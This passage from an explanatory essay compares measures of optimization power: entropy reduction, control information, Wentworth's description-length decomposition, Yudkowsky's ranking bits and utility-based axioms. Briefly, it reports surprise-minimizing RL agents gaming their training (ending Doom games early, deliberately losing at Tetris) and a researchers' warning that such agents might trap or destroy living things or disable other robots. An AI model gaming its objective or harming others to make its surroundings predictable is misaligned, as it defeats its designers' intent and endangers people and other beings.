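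To hold states near the fixed point, the controller must keep taking in information. Touchette and Lloyd based their minimum of 0.59 bits per step on the average stretching over the map's whole chaotic motion. For three other values of r, it ranged from 0.25 bits (at r = 3.595) to 0.79 bits (at r = 3.929). Very close to the fixed point, the controller needs more information because small errors there grow faster than the average, adding 0.83 bits of entropy per step at r = 3.7825.

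In control theory, *invariance entropy* is the smallest data rate that can keep a system inside a given set of states. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) reports that the smallest rate for holding a system at an equilibrium depends on the factors by which small errors grow there. For linear systems, the smallest rate is usually the sum of the logarithms of the factors greater than one, according to *Ergodicity of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2021). If errors double at each step in one direction, quadruple in another and halve in a third, the controller needs 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step.

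These rates measure how hard a system is to confine, regardless of how tightly a controller confines it. A controller needs at least 0.83 bits per step to confine the logistic map to a small interval around the fixed point, and the same minimum applies to an interval a tenth as wide. The narrower interval requires a sensor ten times as fine, but the extra entropy reduction of 3.32 bits happens only once, when the trajectories move into it.

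Excess reduction handles steady regulation better than entropy reduction. Filan's main example is a lid on a bottle of water. Without the lid, the water would probably evaporate or spill, but Filan argues that the lid is just a rigid object, not an optimizer. If the state is whether the water is inside or outside the bottle, the lid keeps the entropy at zero. Anyone can screw on a lid without looking at the water, so the excess reduction is zero too. The controller of the logistic map, which also keeps entropy constant, has positive excess reduction.

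### Whether a settling ball optimizes

Some researchers accept that dynamics can optimize without a controller. Flint holds that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley shows "a weak degree of optimization". *Defining optimization*, another page on Dovetail's wiki, leans towards counting attractors, which are states or groups of states that a system settles into, as optimizers, although it describes agents as more interesting. It suggests that this conclusion seems odd because most people are interested in optimization that is unusual, surprising or impressive, and a very simple system with an attractor is none of these.

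This position is coherent, and it avoids the boundary problem because the room and the thermostat can optimize together. But entropy reduction still doesn't work as a measure of optimization power. Flint calls the ball's optimization weak because the ball can overcome only a few kinds of disturbance. Yet the ball ends at the bottom wherever it started, so it removes as much entropy as a robot that carries it there. Saying that the robot optimizes more strongly would require a different measure.

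Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He argues that if a coin always comes up heads, we can just say so without adding that it wants to. Talk of optimization is useful when an observer can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. For example, most people can predict that a good chess program will win but not which moves it will make. The map to 00000 and the settling ball don't meet this condition, because a plain mechanical description covers them completely.

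The drawback is that the answer then depends on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky calls his criterion "epistemic" and accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might be able to model human brains as machines, without treating people as optimizers. One commenter pointed out that a program can now play provably correct checkers, so by this argument playing checkers requires no optimization. Another replied that a problem can require optimization to solve even if someone has already solved it.

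Filan objects that the criterion fails for anyone who has a program's source code, because they can compute its behaviour mechanically. He wants a definition that lets people check whether an algorithm is optimizing before they run it, and he thinks it should refer to the algorithm's internal details. Entropy reduction can't meet that standard, because it depends only on the distributions of states before and after.

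## Low entropy compared with preferred outcomes

Entropy reduction also ignores which outcomes a controller makes likely, so the one-bit controller whose sensor was always wrong scored as well as the one with the perfect sensor. The same thing happens in larger systems.

A commenter on John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) imagined a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes, and ten heavy rocks to put in them. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. If the rocks are identical and every arrangement is equally likely at first, H(X) is about 44 bits. A worker who always fills the bottom row removes all 44 bits, and so does one who always fills the top row, even if the customer thinks that is the worst possible result. A worker who fills the bottom row nine times in ten and the top row otherwise removes only 43.5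 bits, and so ranks below the one who always fills the wrong row for this customer. Excess reduction gives the same ranking, because the blind maximum is the same for all three workers.

The commenter objected that filling the top row takes more lifting for the same number of bits. Wentworth replied that lifting matters because the energy has other uses, so a full account would include the parts of the world where someone could have used it. This reply addresses the energy the work takes, but not the case of a worker who fills the wrong row.

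### Goals that need high entropy

For some goals, good control requires high entropy. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the player who wants a mismatch shows heads with probability q, and the opponent has worked out q from earlier rounds. The opponent then shows the more likely side, so the player who wants a mismatch wins only when their own coin shows the less likely side.

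| Chance of showing heads | Entropy of the coin shown (bits) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 10% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |

The best play has the highest possible entropy. If the coin lies heads up before each round, the best player's entropy reduction is −1 bit, while a player who leaves it there has an entropy reduction of zero and loses every time. Describing the state as "won" or "lost" doesn't help, because the result for a player who always loses is perfectly predictable and so has zero entropy.

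Other goals need a final state that varies with the circumstances. Suppose a courier takes a parcel from a depot to one of 1,024 equally likely addresses. Delivery raises the entropy of the parcel's location from zero to ten bits, whereas leaving every parcel at the depot would keep it at zero. In this case, we can fix the measure by counting only the uncertainty about the location that remains once the address is known, but we have to know the goal to know that the address matters.

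Another commenter on Wentworth's post described a programmer who speeds up a slow algorithm on a busy server, which frees the server for a wide range of unknown tasks and so presumably makes its state harder to predict. Wentworth answered that the relevant variable is probably the program's running time, not the state of the whole machine. However, the running time of a program that always takes an hour also has zero entropy. To rank the fast program higher, the measure must treat short times differently from long ones, and Wentworth's post proposes a way to do this.

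### Wentworth's decomposition

A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and an agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action with the highest average, Σ p(x)u(x), where p is the distribution of outcomes that the action produces. Wentworth's post turns the utility function into a second distribution, M, which gives high probability to outcomes with high utility. In base 2,

M(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

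where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

An efficient code based on M gives short descriptions to outcomes that are likely under M, as Morse code uses one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". In the best such code, describing outcome x takes log₂(1/M(x)) bits, which equals log₂ Z − u(x). Each extra unit of utility therefore makes the description one bit shorter. If someone wants a house, for example, the code gives short descriptions to states of the world that contain a house and long ones to states that contain a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description.

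Averaging over the outcomes that actually occur gives

log₂ Z − expected utility = H(p) + D(p‖M)

The left side is the average length of a description. The right side splits it into the entropy of the outcomes and the KL divergence from p to M. Since log₂ Z doesn't depend on the action, maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the sum of these two terms.

Suppose there are four outcomes, A, B, C and D, with utilities 3, 2, 1 and 1. Then Z is 8 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 16, and M gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

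| Policy | Expected utility | H(p) | D(p‖M) | Average description (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, 50/50 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C or D, 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always D | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Same probabilities as M | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |

The first two policies have the same entropy, so entropy reduction can't distinguish them. Their 1.5-unit difference in utility comes entirely from the KL divergence, which entropy reduction leaves out. "Always D" also scores higher on entropy reduction than "A or B", although its expected utility is 1.5 units lower.

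Despite the decomposition's name, the agent's objective is not to make the world look like M. The last policy matches M perfectly and still does worse than "always A". When one commenter observed that an agent with full control would reduce the entropy to zero, Wentworth replied that the KL term determines which outcome the agent would choose.

If no action can change the entropy, only the KL term matters, and the best action is the one that brings p closest to M. Wentworth points out that we can always describe a problem so that this is true. Suppose an agent decides whether a fair coin or a fair die will determine the outcome. The outcome has 1 bit of entropy with the coin and 2.58 bits with the die. But if both are thrown either way, and the state includes both results, the entropy is 3.58 bits whatever the agent decides. M doesn't depend on the added details, so the agent's preferences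 stay the same, and the KL term accounts for the whole difference between the two choices. How much of an agent's success counts as entropy reduction therefore depends on what the state includes.

The construction also needs Z to be finite. If utility is the number of paperclips and that number has no limit, Z is infinite and M doesn't exist. Wentworth responds by comparing the lengths of descriptions instead of giving absolute lengths. Every description is infinitely long, but each extra paperclip still makes it one bit shorter.

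### Doubling the utilities

Unlike entropy reduction, the average description length takes account of the goal, and it comes in bits. MacDermott and Oldenziel's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects to it as a measure of optimization power, arguing that these bits are just units of utility under another name. If one action saves three more bits than another, its expected utility is three units higher. But the size of a unit of utility is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves all of an agent's preferences unchanged, including those between gambles.

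In the example, doubling the utilities to 6, 4, 2 and 2 raises the gap between "A or B" and "C or D" from 1.5 bits to 3, but the agent would make the same choices.

Scaling the utilities also changes the split between the two terms. Moving from "A or B" to "always A" removes one bit of entropy on any scale. On the original scale, the move adds half a bit to the KL divergence, so half of the benefit seems to be lost. With doubled utilities, the KL divergence is 0.46 bits for both policies, so the move adds nothing to it. With utilities doubled again, the move lowers the KL divergence by one bit.

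Wentworth acknowledged this freedom, noting that each utility function corresponds to a whole family of distributions. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, found the same freedom from the opposite direction. They began with the probabilities of a system's behaviour and asked what utilities could explain them. They required that utilities be real numbers, that they add up across joint events (apart from a constant) and that more probable events have higher utility. The only formula that meets these conditions is

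u = α log₂ p + β

where β is any constant and α is any positive one. They call α the temperature. When it is close to zero, nearly all the probability goes to the best outcome, and when it is very large, all outcomes become almost equally likely.

Ortega and Braun do give α a meaning: it is the rate of exchange between utility and the resources an agent uses to make decisions. In the simplest version of their theory, the agent maximizes expected utility *plus* α times the entropy. With α = 1, the policy that copies M scores 4 in the example, "A or B" scores 3.5 and "always A" scores 3. High entropy now raises a policy's score, because choosing more precisely takes more resources. This could fix the scale for an agent if we know what resources its decisions take, but preferences alone can't fix it.

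One exchange about Wentworth's post shows how easy it is to mix up the two kinds of bits. A commenter imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe and a person who likes three-quarters of its states, chosen at random. Satisfying this person only reduces the 100 bits to 99.58, however much the person cares. Wentworth called this a feature, since such a large target is easy to hit. He added that utility changes have no meaningful size in themselves, but compression gives them one. But the 0.42 bits saved are a reduction in entropy, which comes from counting states. This reduction doesn't depend on the scale of utility and would be the same for any other three-quarters of the states. The average description length under M does depend on that scale. If the liked states have utility 1 and the others 0, the average description gets 0.25 bits shorter, and if the liked states have utility 100,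 it gets 25 bits shorter.

### Low entropy as a precondition

Touchette and Lloyd defended entropy reduction by arguing that a controller must be able to limit entropy, even if this isn't its aim. Whether that is true depends on the goal and the starting distribution.

If the set of acceptable outcomes (the target set) contains K states, a controller that always reaches it leaves at most log₂ K bits of entropy, so it must remove at least H(X) − log₂ K bits. This requirement is strong when the starting state is very uncertain and the target set is small. With 1,024 equally likely starting states and a single target state, the controller must remove all ten bits. Occasional failures make little difference. A controller that hits the target 99% of the time leaves at most 0.18 bits, and one that hits it half the time must still remove about four. The defence therefore works well for a thermostat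 or for the workers with the rocks.

It is much weaker for a goal that only rules out a few disasters, because the target set then contains most of the states. The person who likes three-quarters of all states needs a reduction of only 0.42 bits. It also fails when the starting state is known. If a room is at exactly 15 °C and should be at 20 °C, a heater that always adds five degrees reaches the target, although it can't reduce entropy whatever the starting distribution.

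The defence fails completely for matching pennies, because a player with no control over the coin, who drops it on the table and shows whatever comes up, plays as well as anyone can.

### Agents trained to avoid surprise

Some researchers have trained agents to minimize entropy and then checked whether the agents did anything useful. Their work draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that organisms act to keep their experiences predictable. MacDermott noted in a comment on Wentworth's post that Friston's theory already contained the same average description length, with preferences written as a distribution.

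*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler reward without preferences. It fits a probability distribution to the states an agent has visited so far in an episode, and rewards the agent with the log probability of each new state. In effect, the agent's own history replaces M. The entropy here measures how much the state varies during an episode, rather than the uncertainty about a single final state.

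One test of surprise minimization used a small version of Tetris, with a board four squares wide and ten high. The estimated entropy was 17.1 for random play, 18.6 for a novelty-seeking agent and 5.2 for the surprise-minimizing agent. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-minimizing agent played almost perfectly and didn't lose, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Surprise-minimizing agents also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom and to keep a simulated humanoid robot from falling off a cliff.

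These results depended on the choice of task. Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered on their own, as a Tetris board does when pieces keep falling, and expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games. In River Raid, the trained agent's estimated entropy was 274.9, slightly higher than the 269.1 for random play.

The training set-up also mattered. In Doom, agents learned to end the game as soon as possible to return to a familiar starting state, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable. In Tetris, an agent could keep entropy low by quickly stacking its pieces in one tower and losing, so the researchers cleared the board after a loss and let the episode continue. Without these changes, low entropy would not have meant good play, even in the games chosen to suit the method.

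The same program could also pursue a goal if given one. When Berseth and colleagues filled the agent's history with pictures of a desired Tetris board, such as a checkerboard, the agent tried to build that board. This is close to Wentworth's construction, with the pictures serving as M.

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings can avoid surprise by looking away. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built an environment with an empty room and a room full of moving particles that the agent could stop by tagging. An agent that minimized the surprise of what it saw often hid in the empty room. Their own agent minimized the entropy of its beliefs about the whole environment. Particles it couldn't see still added to that entropy, so it went to find them and stopped them. A third agent, rewarded only for gaining information, found the particles and watched them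 move.

Rhinehart and colleagues warned that such an agent might trap or destroy living things to make them predictable, and that several robots trained this way might try to disable one another. The agent would have real control, and a measure based on entropy reduction would count all of it as optimization power.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that minimized surprise with agents that maximized it. In a maze, the minimizer stood still and the maximizer found the exit. In a butterfly-catching game, the minimizer caught the butterflies because uncaught butterflies keep changing the scene. The maximizer avoided them. In the Atari game Freeway, the minimizer scored zero.

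They then built an agent that chooses between the two aims by checking which one moves entropy further from the level that random actions produce. It learned to solve the maze, and on a large map it caught more than half the butterflies. On a small map, where both aims moved entropy by about the same amount, it settled on maximizing surprise and learned to avoid the butterflies. In simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents trained on the game's score had about the same entropy as agents that acted at random, so entropy couldn't be used to tell which agents had learned to play.

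## Bits from ranking outcomes compared with bits of control information

Entropy is the same for good outcomes and bad ones, so anyone who wants to measure success has to say which outcomes are better. Yudkowsky's definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* needs only a ranking. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take minus the logarithm:

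ranking bits = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good as x' / number of all outcomes)

The best of eight outcomes scores 3 bits. The second best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good as it, and the worst scores zero. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when good outcomes are very rare. Yudkowsky points out that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match a Shakespeare play.

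Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which they seldom are. A more general version uses a default distribution P₀, the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimizer were absent or idle:

ranking bits = −log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as x')

The comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* give the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its builder thinks that without the robot the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048, so a tidy room scores 11 bits. Under the same default distribution, the state of the room has only 0.006 bits of entropy, which is the most the robot could remove. If the builder becomes more confident that the room would have stayed untidy, the robot's score rises while the entropy it could remove falls. A default probability of zero would make the score infinite, so the default must give every achievable outcome a nonzero probability.

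The score measures a single outcome, so a lucky guess can score as high as a skilled move. To score an action, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore averages the ranking bits over the outcomes the action may produce. With this average, zero no longer means "no optimization". If eight equally likely outcomes all differ in rank, a controller that does nothing scores 1.09 bits on average, because it sometimes gets a good outcome by chance.

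Scores also add up over independent tasks. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post considered a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight states. It scores 3 bits for solving the puzzle once and 6 for solving it twice, though it is no more powerful. The commenter proposed using the total to measure the optimization exerted on particular occasions, and the expected score per run to measure the machine's power.

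The choice of ranking also needs a justification, because any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if we assume a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal to something only if stating the goal and the thing's power shortens the description of what it does. Stating the goal for 30 random tosses takes as long as listing them, so the tosses don't meet this test.

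### Three measures on one system

Suppose the state is a string of three binary digits, all eight strings are equally likely, and the only good outcome is 000. A controller can flip any of the digits. The default is to leave the string alone.

| What the controller does | Entropy removed (bits) | Information used (bits) | Average ranking bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the string and flips every 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
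| Reads the string and flips every 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reads the string and rotates it one place | 0 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Presses a button that resets any string to 000 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

All three measures agree in the first row, and they would agree for any number of states N under the same conditions. A controller that always brings a uniformly distributed state to a single wanted state removes log₂ N bits of entropy. If its actions only permute the states, the blind maximum is zero, so it must use at least log₂ N bits of information. It can't use more, because the state's entropy is only log₂ N bits. The ranking bits are also log₂ N, because the wanted state is one of N.

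In the second row the controller always produces 111. Only the ranking bits register the failure.

For example, the controller in the third row turns 011 into 110 by flipping the first and last digits. Its choice of flips reveals two bits of information about the original string, but the final string is still equally likely to be any of the eight, so this controller does no better than the one in the last row.

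The reset button has the opposite effect. It earns as many ranking bits as the controller in the first row, without using any information.

In other cases, only the ranking bits are positive. If the string always starts as 111, a controller that always flips all three digits needs no information and removes no entropy. It still scores 3 ranking bits against a uniform default.

Yudkowsky describes his measure as the negative entropy, or order, of a system "relative to a preference ordering". Suppose a switch decides whether the world is saved, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, but by the second law of thermodynamics that bit must go somewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The photon doesn't matter to anyone's preferences, so the ranking measure includes the switch but not the heat, whereas the total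 entropy of the two does not fall.

### How information limits success

Despite these differences, choosing a particular default gives a precise link between ranking bits and the information a controller uses.

Suppose a controller reaches its target set with probability p. Suppose we then record its actions over many runs, shuffle them, and replay them in new runs, so that each action is as common as before but is independent of the state. Let q be the probability that these shuffled actions reach the target set. Deriving the relation between p, q and I(X;C) takes three steps.

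1. In the original runs, X and C have their actual joint distribution. In the shuffled runs they are independent. The KL divergence of the first distribution from the second is I(X;C), by the definition of mutual information.
2. Including the final state X' leaves this divergence unchanged, because the dynamics p(x'|x,c) are the same in both sets of runs.
3. Now discard everything except whether X' is in the target set. Discarding detail can never increase a KL divergence, a rule that information theorists call the data-processing inequality.

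What remains is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that comes up "success" with probability p and another with probability q:

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I(X;C)

If success is certain, p is 1 and the inequality becomes

log₂(1/q) ≤ I(X;C)

The left side is the number of ranking bits for reaching the target set when the default is the shuffled controller. With this default, a controller that always reaches the target set can't have more ranking bits than the bits of information it uses.

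Statisticians use the same argument to bound how well a hidden quantity can be estimated from data. Chen, Guntuboyina and Zhang (2014), in *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds*, compare the actual joint distribution of the quantity and the data with one in which the two are independent, then reduce both distributions to success or failure. Esposito (2026), in *Minimax Quantile Bounds via Information Measures*, starts from the same comparison to bound the probability that an estimate falls within a given error. A controller's action changes the state, unlike an estimate, which leaves the hidden quantity unchanged. The argument still works for controllers because it reduces both distributions to success or failure.

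For the controller that reads a three-digit string and flips every 1, shuffled flips produce 000 one time in eight, so q is 1/8 and both sides equal 3 bits. For the reset button, shuffling changes nothing, so q is 1 and both sides are zero. The two sides are also equal for the controller that keeps or flips a single bit, when its sensor errs one time in ten and the bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. This controller succeeds 90% of the time, and its shuffled actions succeed 50% of the time. The KL divergence between these two success rates is 0.53 bits, which equals the information used.

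The divergence is also positive for a controller that does worse than chance. The controller that always produces 111 has p = 0 and q = 1/8, which gives 0.19 bits. The inequality is therefore informative about skill only when p is larger than q.

When success is uncertain, the average number of ranking bits can exceed the number of bits of control information. The controller with the faulty sensor gets one ranking bit in 90% of runs and none in the rest, so it averages 0.9 ranking bits with 0.53 bits of control information. If all successes count as equally good and all failures as equally bad, the excess is at most the entropy of the success-or-failure result, which is never more than one bit.

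### Which blind controller to compare with

Some blind controllers do better than the shuffled one. If the sensor has the same fault but the bit starts at 0 in 90% of runs, the controller ends with a 0 in 90% of runs. Shuffling its actions lowers that to 75.6%, so the divergence is 0.10 bits. But a blind controller that always keeps the bit also ends with a 0 in 90% of runs, so the sighted controller does no better than that one.

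Using the best blind controller as the default is stricter because it succeeds at least as often as the shuffled one, which can only shrink the gap between the two coins. The inequality still holds as long as the sighted controller does at least as well as the best blind one.

The inequality can fail when the default is a worse blind controller. In the earlier 32-button example, one button turns any five-digit string into 00000 and the rest do nothing. Someone who always presses the working button uses no information about the string, but scores 4.02 ranking bits against a default of random presses, which produce 00000 about 6% of the time.

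A more general form of the inequality accounts for these bits. If the default is a blind controller with different action frequencies, the limit becomes I(X;C) plus the KL divergence of the controller's action frequencies from the default's. For a controller that always presses the same one of 32 buttons, I(X;C) is 0 and the divergence from pressing at random is 5 bits, so the score of 4.02 is within the limit of 5 bits. The extra term measures how selective the controller is about its actions before it observes anything. Here that selectivity reflects knowledge of what the buttons do, which I(X;C) doesn't include.

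The ranking score depends heavily on the default, as in the example of the ten-bit password that resets a string of 1,000 random bits to zeros. If the default is to leave the string alone, it would be all zeros with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so resetting it scores 1,000 ranking bits, although a controller that reads the password uses only ten bits of information. If the default is the same controller with its passwords shuffled, the reset happens about once in 1,024 tries, so the score is about ten bits, which is consistent with the inequality.

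The difference of 990 bits comes from the lock. As *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* puts it, a little knowledge goes a long way only where "the world is already set up to allow you to do so". That essay models the world as a string of bits that changes by reversible logical operations. The rules a controller needs to know, written out in full, take up more bits than the controller can optimize, because each optimized bit needs its own instruction. But a regular rule can be compressed into a short loop, such as "do the same for every bit in this block", so the controller may need to hold far fewer bits than it sets.

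As in the five-bit guessing game, how much partial knowledge of the password helps depends on which facts it covers. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives a simple upper limit on success in problems of estimation, and the same formula applies here:

p ≤ (I(X;C) + log₂(2 − q)) / log₂(1/q)

With five bits of information and q = 1/1024, the probability of success is at most 60%. A sensor that always reveals five of the ten digits supplies five bits and leads to success one time in 32. A sensor that reveals the whole password in half of the runs, and nothing in the others, also supplies about five bits but leads to success half the time.

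### Two buttons that are equally easy to press

A common objection is that ranking bits measure how much the environment offers rather than how well the optimizer steers. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world, and the other delivers a taco. Pressing the first earns far more ranking bits.

Suppose that the best world is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely worlds, and that the taco leads to a world in the top quarter. Pressing the first button, which leads to the best world, then scores 100 bits, and pressing the second, which gives the taco, scores 2 bits. These scores depend on the default. If the default is someone who presses one of the two buttons at random, the first button scores 1 bit and the second scores 0. If the default is the shuffled controller, and the controller always presses the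 first button, shuffling its actions changes nothing, so the score is 0.

A comment on the essay about locks supports the middle answer. It argues that a switch between two paths leaves its user with one bit of optimization, because whoever built the switch had already narrowed the future to two possibilities. This seems right about the person at the buttons, but it requires counting the buttons, and not the press, as part of the background.

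The reader who gave the two-button example had anticipated this kind of reply and answered that working out the default distribution "is the entire problem". We have to know how likely a taco is in a given place before we can measure how much optimization it takes to get one. There may or may not be an objective way to choose the default, but the example shows that the choice needs careful thought.

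The size of the outcome space causes similar trouble. Suppose someone looks for the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that allowing programs of up to ten gigabytes, rather than one gigabyte, probably doesn't make the search any harder. But if all programs count equally, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same short program. Another reader imagined adding a vast number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break, all ranked at the bottom. Everyone would then get a very high optimization score just because physics still holds. A realistic default distribution gives broken physics almost no probability, so such outcomes add almost nothing to the score.

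One can also accept that the environment counts toward optimization power. Another commenter pointed out that under Yudkowsky's definition, a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimization power than Einstein. This result is reasonable if the number measures what someone can bring about, though odd if it is supposed to measure intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in reply to the economist Robin Hanson that he doesn't equate intelligence with the number of bits in an arbitrary domain. Measured against a blind default, the idiot would get only as many bits as it takes to pick out the password.

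### Power and effort

Ranking bits also don't measure how hard an optimizer works. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials. Years later, another commenter distinguished power from effort, which are easily confused under the word "optimization". Power is the effect a mind has on the world as seen from outside, however the mind produces it. Effort depends on the search method and the resources each step uses.

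Either measure can give more bits than the other. If an AI's only goal is that the next toss of a certain coin doesn't come up heads, ranking outcomes gives it about one bit at most, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a structure around the Sun to power endless checks that the coin is gone.

Conversely, a trivial method can get a very high score. One critic compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, and in the second, they must form an MP3 file of a nice song. Only two strings solve the first task, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can produce it. Many more strings solve the second, so a solution scores fewer bits, even though writing a good song is much harder.

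Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once. For a mind that tries strings at random and learns only whether each one passes, the first task is harder. He preferred to describe ease of search at a higher level, by how hard it is to find a program that solves the task. His reply is weaker if the test scores how close each string comes to passing, because, as a later commenter noted, the first task would then be much easier than the second.

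*How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion from 2012, gives a cleaner example. In one task, a program receives the numbers x and z and must find a y such that x + y = z. In another, it receives a logical formula and must find values for its variables that make the formula true. The two tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at both, in which case solving either earns the same number of ranking bits. A pocket calculator would then earn as many bits as a machine that could solve any such formula, even though the first task takes only subtraction and no known method solves every case of the second quickly.

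In the same discussion, a critic objected that a "brain-dead" program that tries every possibility would get the highest score. The reply was that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware, its power supply and the time it has. If somebody smashes the machine after a year and it is still searching, it has achieved nothing and gets no credit. This accounts for deadlines but gives no way to compare a system that finishes in a second with one that takes eleven months.

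Information doesn't measure effort either, though it does set a minimum. According to *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019), reliably identifying one of M possibilities takes roughly log₂ M yes-or-no observations when M is large. Ten questions that each halve the remaining possibilities are enough to identify a ten-bit password. Someone who can only try one password after another ends up with the same ten bits and the same access, but needs about 512 tries on average.

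Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Hanson objected that this makes little sense and recommended the economist's production function, which gives a system's output as a function of all its inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources is "a very naive method". In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Division gives them equal scores, though he thought the second was probably much better designed.

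A comparison with random search supports his point. A random search needs about 2⁴⁰ tries, or 1.1 trillion, to find a 40-bit solution, so if each try takes one operation, the first mind is hardly better than random search. An 80-bit solution would take about 10²⁴ tries, so the second mind is roughly 600 billion times faster. Each extra bit doubles the work of a random search, which a ratio of bits to operations doesn't reflect.

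Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson's production function needs a common measure of value for inputs such as memory and computing time, and that a mind's willingness to trade one for the other may reflect its stupidity rather than their real value. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it achieves more with the same resources. It may then be impossible to rank minds that use different amounts of different resources.

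## Measures that count how much better an outcome is

Ranking bits depend on the order of the outcomes but not on how far apart they are. If three outcomes are equally likely by default, the second best scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests that it should score higher in the first case. Such a measure needs utilities, and MacDermott and Oldenziel looked for one in that paper and its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023).

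### Scale and zero point

Utilities describe choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of A and a one-quarter chance of C, then B is three-quarters of the way from C to A on that person's utility scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

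The choices don't determine the utilities uniquely, though. Doubling the utilities showed that the scale is arbitrary. The zero point is arbitrary too, since the person would make the same choices whether A, B and C had utilities of 4, 3 and 0 or of 104, 103 and 100. In general, u and αu + β describe the same preferences for any positive α and any β, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Only ratios of differences are meaningful, because they are the same on every scale. Here, the gap between A and C is always four times the gap between A and B.

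A measure of optimization that changes with α or β therefore depends on an arbitrary choice. Wentworth's average description length changes with α. A formula that the AI safety researcher Alex Altair tried in 2012 changes with β. The version in *Optimisation Measures* divides the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the default's expected utility. With utilities of 4, 3 and 0 and equal default probabilities, the default's expected utility is 2.33. An action that always produces B gains 0.67, so it scores 0.29. Adding 100 to every utility leaves the gain unchanged but lowers the score to 0.0065.

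*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried counting utility from the worst outcome. The score is minus the logarithm of the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Neither α nor β affects the result. In the example, A supplies 4 of every 7 units, so achieving A scores 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome that never happens and has a utility of −1,000 changes A's share to 1,004 of every 3,007 units and raises the score to 1.58 bits. As the added outcome's utility falls, the score approaches the ranking bits, because the differences between the other utilities become small relative to their distance from the worst outcome. MacDermott and Oldenziel wrote, incorrectly, that such an outcome could make the score arbitrarily low, but their objection still holds because an impossible outcome shouldn't change the score at all.

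### Six requirements

The sequel starts from a list of requirements instead of a formula. Let P₀ be the default distribution, P the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and E_P(u) the expected utility under P. The measure Op(P₀, P, u) should have these properties:

1. **Continuity.** Small changes in P₀, P or u make only small changes in Op.
2. **Invariance under positive scaling.** Op(P₀, P, αu) = Op(P₀, P, u) for every α > 0.
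3. **Invariance under translation.** Op(P₀, P, u + β) = Op(P₀, P, u) for every β.
4. **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** Op(P₀, P, u) = 0 whenever E_P(u) = E_P₀(u).
5. **Strict monotonicity.** Op(P₀, P, u) > Op(P₀, Q, u) whenever E_P(u) > E_Q(u).
6. **Convex-linearity.** Op(P₀, λP + (1 − λ)Q, u) = λ Op(P₀, P, u) + (1 − λ) Op(P₀, Q, u) for every λ from 0 to 1.

Under a convex-linear measure, tossing a coin to choose between two actions gets the average of their scores. A measure is convex-linear exactly when each outcome has a score and an action's score is the average over its outcomes. Entropy is likewise the average of the information in individual events, and MacDermott and Oldenziel wanted convex-linearity for the sake of that analogy.

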